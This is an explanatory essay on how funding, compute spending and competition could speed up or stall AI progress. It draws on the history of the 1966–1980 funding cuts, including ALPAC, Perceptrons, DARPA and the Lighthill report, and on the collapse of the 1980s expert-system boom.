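# How investment and competition could speed up or stall AI progress, and what past AI winters show

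## How money, competition and AI timelines are connected

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. Any such forecast depends on assumptions about money, because the most capable systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and about competition, because companies and governments spend more when they fear falling behind. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. But funders have withdrawn before, from machine translation in 1966, from much of the rest of AI in the mid-1970s, and again after a boom in the 1980s.

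An AI timeline means little unless it specifies the ability being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when an ability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built the system; when businesses use it widely; and when it measurably changes society. These dates can be far apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Spending on chips and research most directly affects when an ability first exists.

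### From money to ability

About 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025 went on compute (the calculation used to train, test or run AI systems), according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. Epoch AI put the company's total expenses at $9.7 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion. About $4.1 billion went on compute for research and development, and another $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Staff and everything else, including data, came to $2.9 billion.

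AI developers rent most of that compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (younger firms, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them). These companies make the capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply, because they expect AI developers to keep renting.

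A developer then divides its compute between research and customers. OpenAI's split was about even in 2025. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a minority of the research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12.3% and 22.6%, with wide error bars. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. Most research compute therefore goes to learning what works, which contributes to algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that give the same ability for less compute.

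Training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Bigger budgets seem to account for most of this growth, and better chips for the rest. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, these would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, though the two figures may not cover the same years.

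More compute does not speed up research in proportion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how to verify limits on AI development, puts the relation in one line:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is all installed compute, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. F is the current level of AI capability, and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level. The exponent ε sets how strongly research compute affects the pace of progress. The model sets ε at ½, so quadrupling research compute only doubles that pace. The shares of compute for customers, capability research and safety research must add up to one, so a developer short of chips can give more compute to one only by taking it from another.

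Better models bring in more money, which helps fund further improvements. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed for several gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity. Weaker sales can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly reached $50 billion at the end of November 2026, but the company had expected nearly 20% more. Deutscher (2026) suggested in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that slower sales may be one reason OpenAI had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Expectations matter as much as sales, because a company that spends twice what it earns, as Anthropic did in 2025, depends on investors who expect it to earn more in later years.

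Money also takes time to become compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure for a major upgrade to a chip factory. A funding shock therefore affects the supply of compute only after a delay. When investors became alarmed in November 2026, UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected the US to add in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026).

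### Spending, its growth, and share prices

People often say "the AI boom is slowing" to mean that spending is falling, that spending is growing more slowly, or that share prices are falling.

A company's stock of computing power can keep rising even as its growth rate falls. Suppose a company starts with no chips and spends the same amount every year, while each dollar buys 49% more computing power than it did the year before. If the first year's purchase is one unit, the company owns about 2.5 units after two years, 4.7 after three and 8.0 after four. The stock's annual growth slows from a factor of 2.5 in the second year to 1.7 in the fourth, and it will gradually approach 1.49. If the company then halves its budget, the stock still rises in the fifth year, to about 10.5 units. This calculation ignores chips wearing out and assumes that chips keep improving at the same rate even when less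 money is spent on them. Even so, it shows why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if the growth of frontier compute slows around 2029.

Models differ on whether slower growth in compute means slower progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the level of research compute sets the pace, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips keeps advancing. It even speeds up, because φ rises as AI systems get better at research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and if compute stays flat, the yearly percentage gain shrinks towards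 zero.

This result follows from two assumptions. The first is that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. The second is that algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments, not by the labour of human or AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, a hypothetical runaway in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. If such a runaway is likely, a funding slowdown should matter much less.

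Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and they can fall even as companies raise their spending. In October 2026, the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, lost more than 5.8% while Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their spending forecasts, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). The decline continued, and by 5 November the broader Nasdaq Composite was 11.9% below its October record, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors sometimes reward spending restraint. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a day in September when the chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as investors began to pick out companies that could profit from cutting their AI spending.

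A market crash, a fall in spending and a halt in progress can happen separately. A crash reduces spending mainly at companies that need outside money, because selling new shares then raises less and lenders charge more interest. This affects neoclouds immediately. Hyperscalers can pay from profits for longer, though according to Epoch AI, AI investment already takes up most of their operating profits. Spending can also fall without a crash, if managers decide that the returns are poor. Less spending need not halt progress, since installed chips keep running and researchers keep having ideas. Progress could also stall while spending continues, if current methods stopped improving with more compute.

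### Winters and pullbacks

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The phrase was already in use in 1984, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott described the worst case at a panel discussion, published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. In this scenario, which he thought unlikely, start-ups fail, large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

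Some writers, including Sarma and colleagues, use "AI winter" to mean a slowdown in the research itself. The narrower meaning, a loss of funding, is more useful here because it doesn't assume that research slowed, so we can ask whether losing the money slowed it.

Accounts of how a winter starts also differ. The encyclopedia entry *AI Winter* (2021) summarises the AI researcher Daniel Crevier's view that cynicism spreads from researchers to the mass media and then to funders. Roger Schank of Yale, who spoke on the 1984 panel, thought the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Companies had set up AI groups with barely trained staff, and he feared that these groups would disappoint and that company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. An early sign of a winter would be growing cynicism among researchers if Crevier is right, or poor returns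 for large companies if Schank is.

Sarma and colleagues list five plausible causes of another AI winter: a technical plateau, bottlenecks in compute, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Only the plateau begins with the methods failing. The others could cut off money or chips while the methods were still improving, and such a winter would probably prevent more progress because the methods would otherwise have kept improving.

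A pullback in investment, whether or not it grows into an AI winter, could slow progress by holding back the growth of compute, stop it for a time if laboratories closed and researchers left the field, or redirect it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expect that if AI investments fail to earn revenue, companies may sharply reduce them, and further gains would then depend more on algorithmic progress. A developer short of money might also move chips from research to serving paying customers, which would slow progress at the frontier even while the business looked healthy.

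### Booms and races

A boom may raise the long-term rate of progress, or it may only bring forward progress that would have come later. The two cases can be told apart afterwards, because in the second, progress is unusually slow until the old trend catches up.

Part of the present boom looks like the second case. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leaders start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they hold about 80% of it, and after that they can grow no faster than the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

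Booms can also draw scientists away from research. Schank reported that an official at the US defence research agency complained of having more money than scientists to spend it on. Industry was offering large sums to anyone who would develop products instead.

A race is a contest in which each developer gains from being ahead of its rivals, and so has a reason to go faster than it otherwise would. The most obvious effect is more investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that a firm may invest without believing that transformative AI is close, because it would be catastrophic for a competitor to get there first. Its spending still buys real chips, but is then poor evidence of what the firm believes about timelines.

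Competition also wastes some of the extra money through duplicated work. If five developers each run the same failed experiment in secret, the field pays five times to learn the same thing, and experiments take up a large part of research budgets. Copying offsets some of this waste, because followers can learn from publications and rumours or train their models on the output of a leader's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Cheap copying spreads progress, but it also reduces the reward for paying to develop something first.

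Racing developers may also cut corners on safety. Skipping tests allows an earlier release, but a serious accident could cause a backlash or regulation that ends the boom, so the net effect could be faster or slower AI progress. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, usually so that safety work can catch up. A race makes this harder because a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

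### The kinds of evidence

The two AI winters are the most direct historical evidence of how funding affects AI progress, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of lost money from the effect of methods that were no longer promising. Crashes in railways, telecoms and space flight add more cases, though those technologies may not be comparable to AI.

Measurements of recent progress are far more plentiful, but the factors they track all increased together. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Research staff and methods also changed over those years, so the trend alone can't show whether compute, staff or methods caused the longer time horizons. Financial records are more concrete, but private companies publish little, and the Anthropic figures above rest partly on the company's own projections,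 which were leaked to the press.

Models that estimate AI timelines from spending rely on assumed numbers, such as the exponent of ½ in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Theories of racing have the same weakness, because they have to assume how much winning is worth. Experiments can test how people behave in a race, but they use artificial games with small stakes. Observed races, such as those for weapons, differ from AI in what the winner gets.

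The remaining evidence is expert opinion. Experts know the technology but have no track record of predicting this event, and the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey suggests how much their answers depend on the wording of a question. Sarma and colleagues also mention an older finding, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked.

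## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1980

The first AI winter was a series of separate decisions spread over about a decade. American agencies gave up on machine translation, the US defence research agency stopped paying for open-ended AI research, and Britain's main science funder lost confidence in the field. Support also shifted from neural networks to other kinds of AI. The funders had different reasons, and some began to withdraw before any critical report appeared.

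### Machine translation

In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. According to *AI Winter*, it handled 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. Over the next decade, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work, because they wanted to read Soviet science. In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee, and in April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The Academy published the committee's damning conclusions in *Language and Machines* (1966).

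The committee first asked whether the government needed machine translation at all. Agencies spent only about $13 million a year on all translation, so even a perfect machine would have saved little money. Translators were also plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

The machine translations were also poor. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Human editors could correct the output, but this saved no money, since the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and outside translators charged $33. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

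Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the report, says the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years. It also damaged the field's reputation, so researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. But Hutchins warns against exaggerating the report's effect. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown received no money after 1963. Wayne State University continued its project until 1972, and the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also thinks much of the Air Force's money paid for computer equipment, and estimates that actual spending on American machine translation research was closer to $12 million or $13 million.

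The sponsors lost confidence at different times. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that they had grown more pessimistic and reduced their funding over the previous four or five years, but the committee's figures show a less regular pattern. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $0.7 million a year later. NSF grants, totaled by date, rose from about $0.4 million in 1960 to about $1.5 million in 1964. The NSF was still increasing its support after the CIA had stopped funding Georgetown.

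Some members of the Academy feared that agencies would read ALPAC's report as a reason to end all research on computers and language. They asked the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to set out what the wider field needed. Pierce recommended that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, at four or five centres, which was more than the average of $2 million a year that the government had spent on machine translation. He thought the work had to be done on a large scale because experiments with "miniature models of language" had proved deceptive.

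### Neural networks

The next setback affected only one branch of AI, neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early type called the perceptron, predicted that it "may eventually be able to learn, make decisions, and translate languages". In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such networks could not do.

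The standard example of these limits is a task with two inputs, each on or off, in which the perceptron should output 1 only when exactly one input is on. A single-layer perceptron gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Each weight must therefore exceed the threshold by itself. The threshold cannot be negative, because the total is zero when both inputs are off, and the output must then be 0. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. A second layer of units solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train one.

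Neural network projects had trouble finding major funding until the mid-1980s, according to *AI Winter*. The book *Perceptrons* was only part of the reason. Programs that manipulated symbols, such as statements in logic, already looked more promising, and researchers who worked on them could still get money. *Perceptrons* therefore helped move money within AI, away from the approach that led to today's language models, but it does not explain why funders cut AI as a whole.

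### The US defence research agency

During the 1960s, the agency now called DARPA gave AI researchers millions of dollars. J. C. R. Licklider, who founded its computing division, believed in "funding people, not projects", and his successors let leading researchers such as Minsky and John McCarthy spend the money almost as they liked.

In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required DARPA to fund research directed at military missions instead of basic research without a set goal. Researchers had to show that their work would soon produce useful military technology. DARPA's own study then suggested that most AI research was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. By 1974, AI projects struggled to find funding. The AI researcher Hans Moravec recalled hearing that DARPA staff wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts, worth $2 million a year,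 "to almost nothing".

DARPA's best-known cut was to speech recognition research. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand a limited vocabulary almost as fast as people spoke. The agency believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot. It felt cheated because their system understood English only if the speaker used words in a particular order.

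*AI Winter* dates DARPA's cancellation of Carnegie Mellon's $3 million-a-year contract to 1974. That date is doubtful, because the university still demonstrated two systems when the speech-understanding programme finished in 1976. DARPA may instead have refused to pay for further work. One of the two systems, HARPY, came closer than any other to meeting the programme's original goals, largely because its builders had hand-coded information about likely sentences. Researchers could therefore come close to the written goals and still disappoint a sponsor who had hoped for a more general system.

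### The Lighthill report

British universities depended mainly on the Science Research Council for research money. In the early 1970s the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the University of Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outsider's view from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

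Lighthill divided AI into three parts. The first, advanced automation, aimed at practical tasks such as reading printed text. The second, computer models of the brain and nervous system, aimed to help biologists and psychologists. He placed the third, "Building Robots", between the other two, and it included general-purpose problem solving as well as physical machines. Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had made respectable, if disappointing, progress. He saw little value in Building Robots and expected it to lose prestige and then money. His published survey contained no costed recommendations.

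Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge as the number of pieces increases. If a program looks for a proof by trying every sequence of steps, and can apply any of b rules at each of d steps, it has b^d sequences to try. With 10 rules and 5 steps, there are 100,000 sequences, which a computer that checks a million a second can search in a tenth of a second. With 100 rules and 5 steps, there are 10 billion, which take nearly three hours. With 100 rules and 10 steps, the search takes about three million years.

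More money for computers would hardly help. With 100 rules to choose from at each step, a machine a thousand times faster could search only one or two steps further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

Researchers avoided this problem by using heuristics, rules of thumb that discard most of the options. If a heuristic leaves 2 rules worth trying at each of 10 steps, the program has 1,024 sequences to check. Lighthill agreed that this worked, but he argued that the intelligence came from the people who supplied the heuristics. His example was chess, in which the best programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs and relied on formulas devised by people to judge a position.

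The hardest case for Lighthill was a recent program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it greatly, but a large computer could barely handle this tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from working in a much larger one.

John McCarthy of Stanford University replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. If so, its existence could not show that the field had failed. The disagreement was over whether researchers could find general ways to avoid it, and Lighthill's evidence of slow progress over 25 years could not rule that out. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* also pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited many authors but no specific papers,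 and it rejected his three categories. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, accepted the categories but objected to Lighthill's account of the middle one, arguing that it was basic research with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour.

Donald Michie, who led one of the AI groups at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too hastily and had consulted too few experts abroad. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), the main historical study of the affair, gives some support to the charge of haste, because it found that Lighthill billed the council for 39 days' work. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's in the 1960s, with two main areas and, between them, a bridge marked with a question mark.

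Agar's research in Lighthill's papers found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his report was less independent than it appeared. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council also seems to have worried about cost. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Basic AI research would probably have fared badly by that standard even if its leaders had promised less.

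The effect in Britain was serious, though *AI Winter* exaggerates in calling it a "complete dismantling" of the field, since work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. No major new programme began until the government launched Alvey in 1983. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university had reorganised the work and sidelined Michie. But Agar records that in the same year two advisers to the council recommended "a significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group had been short of both.

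### Broken promises and tight budgets

The usual explanation for these cuts is that researchers promised too much. Some of their predictions were wrong. An online history, *The Lighthill Report*, recounts Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1967, Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson the same year that "freely usable machine translation will be available within 4 to 5 years".

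According to Moravec, researchers were too optimistic in their first proposals to DARPA and delivered much less than they had promised. They felt they couldn't promise less the next time, so they promised more.

The dates of the cuts fit this account only loosely. Simon's ten-year forecast expired in 1967, when DARPA was still generous. Minsky had predicted success within a generation, and most of that time remained when money became scarce. Macdonald made his forecast after most of his project's sponsors had left. Funders seem to have cared less about grand predictions than about the results they expected from particular contracts, as in the speech programme. But grand predictions did count against the field in Britain. Scientists had written to Lighthill in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he cited their letters as a reason to compare past predictions with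 results.

The rival explanation for the cuts is that research money was becoming scarcer anyway. The Mansfield Amendment supports this, because it applied regardless of how well AI was doing. The historian Thomas Haigh, who doubts that there was a first AI winter, links the shift in defence money mainly to laws meant to separate military and academic work. Lighthill called Britain a "poorer country" that could not afford to fund science as uncritically as American military agencies did.

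The ALPAC committee objected to machine translation because it worked badly and met no real need. "Perhaps our attitude might be different if there were some pressing need", its members wrote. Tight budgets cannot explain the decision, since a committee that mainly wanted to save money would hardly have supported a larger annual budget for computational linguistics.

Neither explanation alone accounts for DARPA's cuts. The amendment explains why the agency became stricter after 1969, and disappointing results help explain why AI researchers found the new test hard to pass. The evidence on DARPA is also the weakest, since much of it is researchers' recollections. In Britain, worries about cost probably prompted the review, while Lighthill's own view of good research shaped its conclusions.

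### Dependence on a few funders

These decisions did so much damage because the field had so few sources of money. If each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, a field with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its funding that year. With four equal funders who decide independently, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, although the average loss is the same.

Real funders influence one another, and a critical report paid for by one agency could do harm well beyond it, so having several sponsors gives less protection than this calculation suggests. Lighthill cited the American verdict on machine translation as one of his main examples of failure. His own report then made it harder for AI researchers to persuade DARPA, according to *AI Winter*.

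A new funder with different needs could partly reverse the cuts. ALPAC had considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and Hutchins criticises it for ignoring the needs of business. The University of Texas project stopped in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

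## The boom and collapse of the 1980s

Companies and governments began investing in AI again in the early 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that use skilled people's know-how to make one narrow kind of decision. Governments funded AI research because they feared Japan would come to dominate computing, and the first commercial successes made Japan's plans look more believable. By 1985, according to *AI Winter*, corporations worldwide were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

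### XCON and the market for expert systems

The best-known expert system, XCON, worked out how to assemble minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from about 400 components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Technical editors checked every order for missing or incompatible parts and wrote the assembly instructions. This caused a bottleneck, and Digital had failed to automate the work with conventional software. John McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), recounts how he wrote the first version of XCON at Carnegie Mellon University. (He is not the Drew McDermott who spoke at the 1984 panel.)

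XCON's memory held a description of the order and of the partly assembled computer, and its knowledge was written as if-then rules. In simplified form, one rule was that if the current task was to put circuit boards into a box, the next board connected terminals, and the box had enough free slots of the right type, then XCON should check for panel space. On each cycle, the program compared all its rules with its memory, picked one whose conditions were true and carried out its instruction. That changed the memory, so different rules applied on the next cycle. If two rules fitted, XCON generally preferred the one that took more facts into account, so a rule for a special case could override a general one.

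A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A program that tried every sequence would have to check 3^1000 of them, a number with 478 digits. XCON avoided this combinatorial explosion with little searching, because its rules contained enough information to pick the right next step. Lighthill's objection that the intelligence came from the people who supplied the heuristics applies fully to XCON. But Digital wanted its editors' expertise in a form it could copy, not a machine that could reason in general.

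In a test on 50 recent orders in late 1979, XCON made 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not normally work out. It did worse in regular use. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Around two-fifths of those reports were due to misunderstandings or data-entry errors, so XCON was at fault in roughly a quarter of orders. It improved as Digital corrected it, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

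Estimates of how much XCON saved Digital differ widely. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh reports Digital's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year, and *AI Winter* gives $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. The difference matters because upkeep was expensive. By 1989, Digital employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), the total would have been about $6 million a year, which is small beside $40 million but nearly as much as the lowest estimate of savings. However, these staff also maintained systems other than XCON.

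XCON had about 750 rules when Digital began using it and 6,200 by 1987. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen found in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that about half of the rules changed every year. New products required new rules, and the old ones were hard to follow because programmers had added them piecemeal, whenever an expert spotted a mistake. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in 1980, they cut it to about 500 rules while giving it new abilities. In 1987 XCON still worked well, but it was becoming so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it again, in a new language designed for the purpose.

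Maintenance also required people with unusual skills. Digital's own engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over XCON. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Companies that had bought expert systems because human experts were scarce now needed people to maintain them, who were also scarce.

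These costs became clear only after the boom was under way. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the new companies, recalled that they were forming at "what seemed like one a week". Four of the leading start-ups, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, and customers had to supply the rules themselves. Other companies, such as Symbolics, sold Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

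### The race with Japan

In 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could converse and reason like people. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes. The figures below for Japan and Britain come from *AI Winter*. Most of the American figures come from Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records, though former staff gave them many documents.

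| Programme | Dates | Money | Aims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japanese government) | 1982–1992 | $850 million | Computers that converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason | Ended without reaching these goals |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence, by way of better chips, faster computers and AI software | No machine intelligence, but advances in computers, speech recognition and planning |
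| MCC (American companies) | From 1983 | $300 million in eight years | Shared research on computer design, software, chip packaging and design tools | Began to break up around 1994 |
| Alvey (British government) | From 1983 | £350 million | Computing research, including AI | Revived British AI research, but lost its funding for a second phase |

The American government's programme is the best evidence of how fear of a rival affected spending. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left researchers with more good ideas than money. In September 1982 he proposed spending roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years, on top of the existing budget. He justified the amount by citing competition with Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips within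 a decade.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, then had to persuade Congress. He and Kahn visited Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong approach. Cooper still presented Japan to Congress as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument.

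Congress needed little persuasion. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and pioneer of expert systems, had been warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government spent heavily on such systems. He was not neutral, since he had long received DARPA money and had co-founded three companies, but his warning worked. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended "a substantially higher" amount.

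The Reagan administration was already expanding the military, so fear of Japan was only one motive. To win over the armed services, Cooper promised them a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and software to help commanders manage battles. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), presented the whole effort as a way to solve "critical problems in defense". Even without fear of Japan, there might well have been a programme of some kind. The evidence that this fear helped secure funding is strongest for Congress, where Roland and Shiman judge that the argument about Japan mattered more than either the military products or DARPA's reputation.

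The threat also led American companies to cooperate. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, gathered eighteen industry leaders to plan the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), partly in response to warnings about Japan. Members shared the cost of research and the rights to use the results. In 1984 Congress reduced the damages that companies in such ventures could face under competition law. MCC's money came from its members, many of whom were wary of accepting government funds, although Haigh describes it as government-sponsored.

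MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc, in which Douglas Lenat tried to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc probably cost much less than the more than $500 million that Haigh says it received from MCC, since Roland and Shiman give a figure of $300 million for all of MCC's research over eight years.

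Governments contributed only a small part of the money behind the boom. Strategic Computing spent $68.2 million in 1985, while corporations were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Much of the government money did not go to AI either. Strategic Computing's AI research received $19.8 million in 1986, about a fifth of the programme's usable budget, although some of its military applications also involved AI. The race between governments mattered more for research than for total spending, because corporate AI departments mostly built systems for their employers' own use.

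### How the boom ended

The makers of Lisp machines were the first to collapse. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and these improved faster than Lisp machines did. Software firms then wrote good versions of Lisp for the workstations. By 1987 even some desktop computers were as powerful as a Lisp machine, so customers had no reason to pay extra for one. According to *AI Winter*, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year.

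Digital's experience with XCON had already hinted at this. XCON never needed a Lisp machine, because it ran on Digital's own general-purpose computers. On one of these, it took about 15 minutes to process an order when its underlying software was written in Lisp. Tests in 1981 suggested that a version in another language, BLISS, would take about a minute and a half.

The Lisp machine market crashed because ordinary computers were improving quickly. The crash ruined suppliers but did not make compute scarcer, and anyone who still wanted to do AI research could do more of it for the same money.

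Expert systems declined more slowly, for several reasons. They could not learn, and they were brittle, meaning they could make absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. Customers also had little use for an empty shell, since most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge to put into it. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that many expert systems handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases perfectly would not save doctors much time, because they spend most of their day on other things.

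Some uses of expert systems survived. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes successes in credit decisions at American Express and in scheduling at airlines, and makers of database software added rule-based features to their products. The main vendors also stayed in business through most of the 1990s. Other companies bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived into the 2000s. But expert systems had become one software technique among many, and corporations no longer treated them as a reason to invest in AI.

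Government funding began to shrink before DARPA's leaders turned against AI. In December 1985, President Reagan signed a law that required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The administration had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but only about $104 million was available after Congress made cuts and set aside $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The budget for new computer designs fell the most, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million.

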